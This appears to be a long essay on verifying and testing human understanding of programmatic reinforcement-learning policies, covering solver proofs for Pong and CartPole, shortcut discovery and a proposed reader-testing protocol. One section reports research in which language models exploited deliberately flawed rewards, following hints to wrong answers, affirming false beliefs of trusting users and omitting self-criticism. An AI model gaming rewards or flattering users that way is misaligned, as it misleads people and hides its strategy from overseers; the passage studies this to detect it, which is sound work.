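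Bastani and colleagues' clearest example of a proof concerns a simplified Pong, where they wanted to prove that the player's paddle never misses the ball. The ball bounces off the top and sides of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the paddle moves along the bottom. The state consists of five numbers: the ball's two coordinates, its two velocities and the paddle's position. A decision tree with 15 tests and 16 endings chooses whether the paddle moves left, moves right or stays. The proof takes four steps.

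1. **Make "never" finite.** They assume that the ball moves up or down by at least one unit per time step. A ball that starts in the upper half and moves down therefore reaches the bottom within 20 steps, and only the paddle can send it back up. It is enough to prove that every such ball is moving up again within 40 steps. It will then bounce off the top and come down through the upper half, so the same argument applies again.
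2. **Write the policy and the game as formulas.** Each path through the tree becomes a set of inequalities and an action. The rules of the game give the next state, *f*(*s*, *a*), for each state *s* and action *a*.
3. **State the property.** If "down" means that the ball is in the upper half and falling, and "up" means that it is rising, the property is

   down(*s*₀) and *s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀, π(*s*₀)) and … and *s*₄₀ = *f*(*s*₃₉, π(*s*₃₉)) ⇒ up(*s*₁) or … or up(*s*₄₀).

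4. **Search for a violation.** The solver Z3 keeps everything to the left of the arrow and looks for a case in which the ball rises in none of the 40 states. If it finds one, the numbers describe a game that the agent loses. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every permitted starting state. There are infinitely many of these, so no amount of testing could cover them.

The tree had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a losing game. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined this game, found a region of states in which the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action there. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also solved the problem. Each check took under five seconds.

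They verified trees for other tasks too:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong | 31 | The paddle never misses | Proved after a repair |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | The pole stays up for 10 steps | Proved |
| Cart-pole, staying in place | 3 | The pole returns to upright | Proved for small disturbances |
| Atari Pong | 769 | Small changes in the inputs do not change the action | Measured at five states |

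Both cart-pole proofs use simplified equations of motion. The result in the third row also required a different teacher, because an earlier tree with a perfect reward kept the pole from falling but did not bring it to rest.

In Atari Pong, the solver took under three seconds per state to find how far the inputs could change before the tree's action changed. A leading tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. This is good evidence that a computer can check trees more easily than neural networks, even when the trees have hundreds of tests.

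### Proofs over longer episodes

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) checked six decision trees for the pole-balancing task CartPole, three made with VIPER and three with a newer method. All six had near-maximal rewards and passed a check of ten steps, which is a short time to balance a pole, but none passed a check of 200 steps. One of the VIPER trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,300 of including such a start.

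König and colleagues' verifier tracks whole regions of states instead of individual states. It starts with a box that contains every permitted starting state and cuts it wherever the tree's thresholds require different actions. It then moves each piece one step forward according to the physics, encloses the result in a new box, and repeats. If no box ever leaves the safe region, the policy is proven safe. The verifier can raise false alarms because the boxes can be slightly larger than the regions they enclose.

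Cutting is simple because each test in these trees compares one variable with a threshold. But the number of boxes can grow quickly, and the verifier often runs out of memory.

König and colleagues also used the failures for training, tracing each unsafe region back to earlier states and training the tree further from there. In CartPole, the average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but no tree reached 200, and the average reward fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. Results were better in Mountain Car. None of the original trees could be relied on to reach the goal within 200 steps from every start, but 53 of 60 training runs produced a tree that provably did. When the extra training used only ordinary starting states, 46 runs succeeded.

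### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a policy alone covers only which actions it chooses. To prove that a Mountain Car policy reaches the goal, a solver also needs formulas for the valley and the engine. Bastani and colleagues had no such model of Atari Pong, so they could check how sensitive the 769-node tree was to its inputs but not whether it would lose. Even with a model, the proof may not hold if the real environment differs from the model.

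Someone also has to think of each property to check, because a solver can examine all the states in a model but only checks the requirements it is given. Nobody had required the steel-mill program to keep making progress, so it passed every safety proof and still got stuck.

Distillation creates another gap if the original network remains in use. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, studied simulated drones that cooperate to capture three targets on a grid. They distilled each drone's network into a tree with about 1,800 tests. For a team of five drones, the trees met 16 of 18 requirements. The checker estimated the probability of a collision at 0.3%, within the limit of 1%. It also estimated that the team would capture all three targets in 43.8% of episodes, short of the required 50%.

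The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of cases. This sounds close, but an episode has 200 steps. In the worst case, the disagreements could add

200 × 0.021 = 4.2

to the probability of a collision. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, this guarantees nothing about the networks. Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated 10,000 episodes with the networks and found collisions in 0.2%. That is reassuring, but it is a test and not a proof. The figures also assume that the drones start at random positions, so they may not hold if the drones start close together.

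### Noticing the wrong object in Pong

Reading part of a policy can reveal a fault that nobody had thought to check for. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces the SCoBots agents whose Pong tree had actions called LEFT and RIGHT for a paddle that moves up and down. These agents first turn the image into a list of objects, then compute relations such as distances. The last stage is a decision tree that VIPER distils from a small network, and whose tests all use these named objects and relations.

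In one Pong position, the path through the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers looked into this and found that the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a short delay. The heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%, so an agent can play well by watching the opponent.

To confirm the fault, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The scores of both the SCoBots and ordinary neural agents fell to about the level of random play. A common method for explaining neural agents, which highlights the parts of the image that matter to a decision, had not revealed the fault. It had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked sensible. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, which could play both versions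 of the game.

The researchers could find this fault by noticing that the tree used the opponent's paddle where a reader would expect the ball, without having to predict the agent's every move. The experiment with the invisible opponent would have exposed the fault in the neural agents even if no one had read the tree, but the tree gave the researchers a reason to try it.

A text search can do the same for a program too long to read. If the opponent's position appears nowhere in the code, including inside the primitives, the policy cannot use it directly. If it does appear, the policy may still not use it, because the line that contains it may never run or may not affect the action. An engineer can find out by running that part of the program with different values. Such tests miss faults that arise only when several parts interact, as with the heating and the windows.

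### Changing a line

Kohler and colleagues found a milder form of the same fault in a Pong program from INTERPRETER, their distillation method. One of its six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle. They replaced that variable with the height of the ball:

```
if Ball.x <= 0.05:
    if Ball.y <= 0.25:      # previously Enemy.y
        return "LEFT"
    else:
        return "RIGHT"
```

The edited program did as well as the original in the ordinary game, as expected, since the two heights are almost always the same. It did just as well in a version where the opponent stops moving after returning the ball, while the original program did worse there. This repair changed one word, whereas Delfosse and colleagues had trained a new agent to remove the fault.

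In Seaquest, Kohler and colleagues wanted to change the agent's goal. The game rewards shooting enemies but not bringing rescued divers to the surface, so the original program rarely did so. They added two lines at the top:

```
if diver_0.x > 0:
    return "UP"
```

The share of cases in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. Because the new test comes first, it overrides the rest of the program whenever it holds, so the editors didn't need to know how the other tests worked together. But a reader could easily misunderstand the edited program, because the code doesn't show whether `diver_0` is a diver in the water or one already on board, and elsewhere the program spells such names with a capital letter.

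Their third change combined two programs. No single INTERPRETER program could match the neural agent in Tennis, so they made one program for when the player is above the net and another for when the player is below it. A single test on the two players' positions decides which program runs. The combination performed better than one program of the same total size.

These edits support the claim that people can modify programmatic policies, at least when they know what they want to change. Kohler and colleagues already knew about the Pong fault from the earlier work, and they edited programs made by their own method. The experts in their survey judged such programs easy to adjust, but did not have to adjust one. An edit can also have side effects its author does not foresee, so people still have to run the program to measure how well the edit worked.

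### Strategies written in plain words

An experiment with language models gives further evidence that readable instructions can expose an unwanted strategy. Researchers compared reinforcement learning, which raises a model's reward by changing its weights, with prompt optimisation, which does so by rewriting only the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. To optimise the prompt, a second language model repeatedly looked at examples and their rewards and proposed better instructions.

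The researchers deliberately built a flaw into the reward in each of three settings:

- In a multiple-choice test, half of the questions contained a hint at a wrong answer, and the model earned reward for following it.
- In conversations about false beliefs, the model earned reward for agreeing with users who trusted AI uncritically, but not with sceptical users.
- In a word game, the model had to criticise its own answers. Admitting a mistake could cost it reward, because another model read the criticism when grading.

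When an optimised prompt made the model exploit the flaw often, the prompt described the strategy in a clear majority of cases. Models trained by reinforcement learning exploited the flaws at similar rates but mentioned doing so less consistently in their written reasoning. In the conversations, one optimised prompt instructed the model to look through the user's history for signs of trust, then confirm or reject the belief accordingly. A reader would recognise the problem immediately, even without being able to predict the wording of any reply.

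The researchers then had a language model delete the offending instructions. Scores on the flawed reward generally fell, exploitation became less common, and performance on the intended task improved.

Deleting the main instruction did not always remove the behaviour, because instructions to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance" still tended to make the model support users' false beliefs. A prompt may also leave out a strategy that the model follows without being told. In an early version of the word game, the model often omitted criticism of its answers even before optimisation. In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning.

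These results on prompts apply only partly to programmatic policies. A prompt works through a neural network, and nobody can work out the reply by hand or use a solver to derive it from the text. A program determines the action exactly, but it may not describe the strategy, just as no line of the Maze program mentions following a wall. A reader is more likely to notice an unwanted strategy in code if the strategy depends on a variable with a revealing name, such as the opponent's position in Pong.

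### Checking and understanding

These benefits are real, but most of them don't show that people understand the policy. Bastani and colleagues wanted policies that computers could verify, and distinguished this from earlier work aimed at interpretability. Kohler and colleagues consider deep VIPER trees too large for people to simulate. Farooq and Iqbal treat their full trees as something for a computer to verify. For people auditing a drone's behaviour, they suggest extracting 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions.

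Solvers can also check policies that nobody considers readable. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes much the same procedure for neural networks, in which a solver takes a policy and a safety property and returns a guarantee or a counterexample. A successful proof therefore doesn't show that people understand a policy, since a solver can produce one for a neural network too.

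Finding and repairing a fault requires some understanding. Delfosse and colleagues understood which object their Pong agent was following, and Bastani and colleagues understood why their paddle missed a ball near the edge. But both groups were examining their own agents, and each answered only a narrow question. Neither result shows that other readers could find the fault, or that anyone could predict a whole game.

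Researchers should therefore specify whether a claim about a programmatic policy concerns checking or understanding. "Z3 has proved that this tree never loses simplified Pong if the ball moves up or down by at least one unit per step" is a claim about checking, and it can be true even if no one has read the tree. If the claim is instead "An engineer who studies this tree for ten minutes can say which way the paddle will move", it concerns understanding, and researchers can support it only by asking engineers to try.

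## Which test would separate real understanding from surface legibility?

To show that people understand a policy, researchers need to ask questions that readers cannot answer just by knowing the task, trusting the names in the code or working through one line at a time. Nobody has tested readers of programmatic policies with such a set of questions, but researchers have solved parts of the problem in experiments with other kinds of models.

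### Measuring what an explanation adds

People, like language models, can often predict a model they know nothing about just by giving the right answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed an experiment that rules this out. One neural network judged whether an excerpt from a film review was positive, and another judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers tested whether five methods of explaining such networks helped 32 undergraduates to predict them. The main test had four stages:

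1. Students studied 16 examples with the correct answers and the network's answers.
2. They predicted the network's answers for 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the same new cases again.

In a second test, students saw a case, the network's answer and a slightly altered version of the case. They predicted the network's answer for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one.

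In the main test, the network got about half of the new cases wrong, so students could not reliably predict its answers just by knowing the correct ones. In the second test, about half of the alterations changed the network's answer. Students also had to answer every question, so a method could not score well by covering only a few easy cases.

Only two methods clearly improved accuracy. LIME, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an answer, raised it by 11 points from about 71% on the income data. A method that compares each case with a typical example raised it by 10 points from about 63% on altered cases. Both estimates have a margin of about nine points either way. Students rated a combination of the other four methods among the best, but it brought no clear improvement.

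Like the highway experiment, the main test had no control group that repeated it without explanations, so practice could explain part of any improvement. Most methods brought little or no improvement, so practice probably contributed little, but a control group would show whether it did. Researchers still use both tests. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares the predictions that people and language models make before and after an explanation, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses altered inputs.

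### Comparing readers with people who see only examples

Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires that people who study a learned program do better than people who study only the data. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested this with 43 students who knew the logic programming language Prolog. The students had to work out when a reaction between made-up chemicals gives off heat. A learning algorithm had found the hidden rule from examples, and the rule had the same structure as "X is a grandparent of Y".

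One group first tried to find the rule from the same examples. Only one of its 22 students succeeded, and the researchers left that student out of the scores. The others averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, and 5.24 after they saw the learned rules. A second group, which saw the rules from the start, averaged 4.33.

This is good evidence that the rules helped, though the first score is oddly low. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing on those alone would earn 2.5 points on average. Many students probably answered "don't know", as some had in an earlier experiment in the same paper. Requiring an answer to every question, as Hase and Bansal did, would have given a fairer baseline.

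In that earlier experiment, 78 students read short programs that defined family relations. Every program called its relation "p", so students had to infer what "p" meant. Some students saw the basic relations named "father" and "mother", while others saw them named "q1" and "q2". Muggleton and colleagues conclude that familiar names made the programs easier to understand.

Students who recognised a relation also answered more questions about it correctly. For "ancestor", they averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. Only 32 students recognised "ancestor", which has four rules, while 54 recognised "great-grandparent", which has eight rules in one of its two versions. The definition of "ancestor" refers to itself, so a reader has to work out what happens when it applies repeatedly, much as with a loop.

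### Noticing when a model is wrong

A person who can predict a model's output may still miss its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model with either two or eight features, and only some of them could see its formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predicted prices, so only the presentation differed.

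For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people given an eight-feature model with its formula hidden, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate on average.

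The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices.

In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they learned about the model. Those who could see its formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than similar participants had in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, and seeing the formula was then barely a disadvantage. The researchers suspect that the details of the formula had distracted people from the apartment.

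A test of programmatic policies should include mistakes for readers to find and should not mark the unusual cases for them. Readers should also commit to an answer before they see what the agent does.

### Watching the agent instead

Watching an agent is often easier than reading its program, so researchers need to know how much people learn from watching. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) trained a neural agent to reach a goal in a grid of four rooms. The agent always started in the same room during training, and it usually failed when it started in a different one.

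Three groups of ten people each watched ten videos of the agent. The first group saw random runs from the usual room. The second saw runs that included the moments when the agent was most certain of its action. The third saw runs in which the researchers first steered the agent to various places around the grid and then let it continue on its own. Participants then saw the beginning of a run in the unfamiliar room and chose which of three videos they thought came next.

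The third group chose correctly 36% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The other groups scored 15% and 4%. They may have done so much worse than chance because one of the wrong videos showed an agent that succeeded, and Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. When other participants had to predict only whether the agent would succeed, accuracy was similar for all three kinds of video, between 63% and 69%.

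These groups were small, but the study shows that the choice of recordings matters. A control group that watches only ordinary runs may do so badly on unusual ones that almost any program looks helpful by comparison. A fair control group needs recordings from varied starting points.

### A combined protocol

No published experiment includes all these precautions. The following protocol combines the earlier designs with some additions for programmatic policies, and it is untested.

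A small invented policy can illustrate it. A robot has to carry a parcel along a corridor 100 metres long, with a charger at one end and the customer at the other. Every metre uses half a percentage point of its battery. Its program is:

```
if the battery is below 40% and the charger is nearer than the customer:
    go one metre towards the charger
otherwise:
    go one metre towards the customer
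```

If the robot is already at the charger, the first action makes it stay there and gain one percentage point.

Anyone can work out the robot's next action, but it is harder to see that a robot that leaves the charger with 60% battery will never deliver its parcel. After 41 metres, its battery is at 39.5%, so it turns back. It reaches the charger with 19%, charges to 40% and sets off again. One metre later it is at 39.5% and turns back, and it repeats this short trip forever. To succeed, it must leave with at least 64.5%, because its battery has to stay at 40% or above for the first 49 metres.

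**Groups.** The researchers randomly assign participants to four groups. Everyone gets the same description of the task and the same study time, for example 20 minutes. The groups differ in what else they receive:

- nothing
- recordings of the agent from varied starting points
- the program with its original names and comments
- the program with neutral names and no comments

Comparing the programs with the recordings shows what people gain from reading the code instead of watching the agent. Comparing the two versions of the program shows how much readers rely on names. Readers who do well only with the original names may have guessed the behaviour from them. This control serves a similar purpose to the check for leaked labels that Poché and colleagues recommend. The neutral version should still use ordinary words for basic actions such as "go one metre", because readers need to know what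 these do.

Muggleton and colleagues define a program's comprehensibility by how well people can use it "after brief study and without further sight". This definition partly measures memory. An engineer normally has the code at hand, so readers in this protocol can keep looking at it.

**Surprising states.** Before the main test, a separate pilot group reads only the task description and predicts the agent's action in many states. A state is surprising if the policy's action differs from the group's most common prediction. For instance, most people would probably expect a robot at the charger with 45% battery to keep charging, but this one leaves. Half of the test questions should concern surprising states and half ordinary ones, and none of these states should appear in the recordings. If hardly any states are surprising, people can already predict the policy's actions without reading it.

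The task should also be unfamiliar. Ai and colleagues first tested learned strategies on noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well. They then disguised the game as a contest for territories on three islands, which left participants more room to improve.

**Questions.** The test includes six kinds of question, and readers get no feedback until the end:

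1. *Next action.* The participant sees a state and predicts what the agent will do.
2. *Changed input.* The robot is 45 metres from the charger with 38% and turns back. What would it do at 55 metres? It would go on, because the customer is now nearer. As in Hase and Bansal's design, about half of the changes should alter the answer.
3. *Whole episode.* What is the smallest charge with which the robot can leave the charger and still deliver its parcel? Participants write down an answer instead of choosing from videos, because readers in the study by Bashir and colleagues could rule out some videos without fully understanding the program.
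4. *Planted fault.* The researchers change one line and state what the policy should achieve. Participants have to find a starting point from which it fails. They don't see the original program, since comparing the two texts would reveal the changed line. The group with recordings watches the faulty agent instead.
5. *Requested edit.* Readers of the program add a rule so that the robot always delivers, whatever its charge when it starts at the charger. The researchers run the result from many starting points.
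6. *Written explanation.* Participants explain why the policy succeeds or fails.

Researchers need to word these tasks carefully. In the requested edit, if a reader makes the robot wait until it has 50% charge, it will turn back after 21 metres. If the reader chooses 100%, the robot will succeed, but the reader doesn't need to understand the threshold to choose that. The request should therefore ask for the lowest whole percentage that works, which is 65%.

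Every question has a fixed time limit. A robot that starts at 60% charge takes 103 steps to go out, return and charge to 40%. Tracing this by hand at five seconds per step takes more than eight minutes, so with a two-minute limit, a reader has to find a shortcut instead of tracing every step.

After each prediction, participants also state how likely they are to be right, and the researchers report this separately from accuracy. If readers are 85% sure on average but only 25% right in surprising states, the code has made them overconfident. Readers' general opinions of a model are less useful. In the first apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people expressed more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but they did not follow it more closely.

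The researchers repeat the test with programs of different lengths, such as 5, 20, 80 and 320 lines. They need several programs of each length, because one program may be hard to understand for reasons unrelated to its size. In one series, the longer programs behave the same as the short ones, which isolates the effect of extra code. In another, the longer programs handle more situations, as real policies do.

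Longer programs may even make readers perform worse. In the island game, people who saw the learned rules did better than people who practised alone on positions they could win in two moves. The rule for winning in three moves had seven clauses, and the performance of people who saw it fell. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes a "cognitive window" that could explain this. It conjectures that a learned program harms understanding if learning it overloads working memory, and doesn't help if applying it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem with less prior knowledge.

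Before the test, the researchers write down the claim and the result that would refute it. They might claim that engineers can understand an 80-line policy in 20 minutes, and agree to withdraw that claim if reading the program improves their accuracy in surprising states by less than 20 points.

### How overall accuracy can hide the difference

Suppose that 90% of the states a robot meets are ordinary and 10% are surprising. One group of people has only the task description. A second group reads a program that they understand fairly well, and a third reads one that is merely legible. With invented but plausible results, their scores might be:

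| Group | Ordinary states | Surprising states | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 95% | 20% | 87.5% |
| Program that readers understand | 96% | 65% | 92.9% |
| Program that is merely legible | 95% | 25% | 88.0% |

The overall score weights each result by how often the states occur. For the group without a program, it is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%.

Reading the merely legible program raised readers' overall accuracy in predicting the agent's actions by only half a point. Without the control group, a researcher could report that these readers predicted 88% of the actions, which would look like good evidence of understanding.

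Overall accuracy is also a poor way to tell the two programs apart, since their readers' scores differ by just 4.9 points. In surprising states, they differ by 40 points. Compared with having no program, the understood program improves accuracy in those states by 45 points and the merely legible one by 5.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two programs at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 560 answers per program if they sample states in proportion to how often they occur. If they use only surprising states, they need about 20. Both figures assume that all answers are independent, so researchers would need more if each reader answers many questions.

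A test with equal numbers of ordinary and surprising states gives overall scores of 57.5%, 80.5% and 60%. This makes the difference obvious, but the overall scores no longer measure how often people would be right in normal use, so the researchers should report scores for each kind of state separately.

Even the readers who understand their program fairly well are wrong in 35% of surprising states. That may be acceptable for a parcel robot, but not for a vehicle if those are the states in which it could hit someone.

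### What each kind of question shows

| Question | What a good result shows | How someone could succeed without understanding | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action, ordinary states | The person can predict routine behaviour | By expecting whatever is sensible | Low, with seconds per answer |
| Next action, surprising states | The person knows something specific to this policy | By tracing the code | Low, plus a pilot group |
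| Changed input | The person knows what would alter the action | By tracing the code twice | Low |
| Whole episode | The person sees how many decisions combine | By recognising a strategy from another task | Medium, with minutes per answer and a simulator |
| Planted fault | The person can tell where the policy misses its purpose | By trying extreme starting points | Medium, because someone must design the faults |
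| Requested edit | The person can change the behaviour on purpose | By overriding the rest of the program | High, with long sessions and checks for side effects |
| Written explanation | The person can give reasons for the behaviour | By repeating comments or names | High, because people must grade every answer |

A small study could begin by asking readers to predict a policy's next action in surprising states and its behavior over a few whole episodes. These questions take fairly little effort to run, and together they identify both readers who rely on common sense and readers who can only trace the code. Supporting a claim that people can repair a policy also requires the more demanding tests.

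### Objections

The results depend on who takes the test. In a pilot study for the family relations experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that 13 of 16 computer science students with a strong background in Prolog solved each question correctly. In the main experiment, students with less experience averaged about 4.2 out of 7 on the "ancestor" relation. Researchers should therefore recruit people like those who will use the policy. Testing beginners and experts separately would show whether a result holds for both groups. But a failed test can't prove that nobody could understand the program, because better training or another week of study might have helped.

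A reader may be able to predict behaviour without being able to explain it. For example, they may know that the robot never arrives when it starts at 60% charge, but not know why. Researchers can test whether the reader knows the cause by changing the environment. In a 60-metre corridor, the same robot delivers its parcel because it passes the halfway point before its battery drops below 40%. A reader who understands the cause can work this out, but one who has only memorised the earlier result will probably get it wrong.

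Written explanations provide further evidence of understanding. Ai and colleagues graded participants' descriptions of their strategies from 0 to 4, with 4 for a correct causal explanation. Participants who described one-move or two-move wins well usually chose the correct moves too. Nobody described a three-move win well, yet the groups chose the right move on those questions between 48% and 74% of the time. People can therefore choose correctly without being able to explain their strategy. Grading explanations also favours people who write well, so it should supplement the predictions rather than replace them.

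Participants can also compute actions by rote. This doesn't matter if the claim is that people can check single decisions, because checking them only requires following the rules correctly. If the claim is about the whole policy, time limits and long episodes make it less useful to trace the program step by step, but a very fast reader may still trace a short program, and a slow reader may run out of time despite understanding it. Researchers could ask some participants to think aloud, which would show whether they found a shortcut or followed the steps.

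If a policy is deterministic and the simulator is accurate, running the code predicts the policy's behaviour better than any reader can, and nobody should rely on a person to predict step 80 of an episode. This is the most practical objection to testing readers' predictions, but someone still has to decide which situations to simulate and whether the resulting behaviour is acceptable. A simulator also can't show what the robot will do in a building that nobody has modelled.

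To test whether reading a policy's program helps even when a computer does the predicting, researchers can give two groups a simulator and only one of them the program. Both groups would search for planted faults with the same time and number of simulator runs. If the group with the program finds more faults, the program's readability has practical value. If both groups find equally many, reading the program did not help with that task, however well people understood it.
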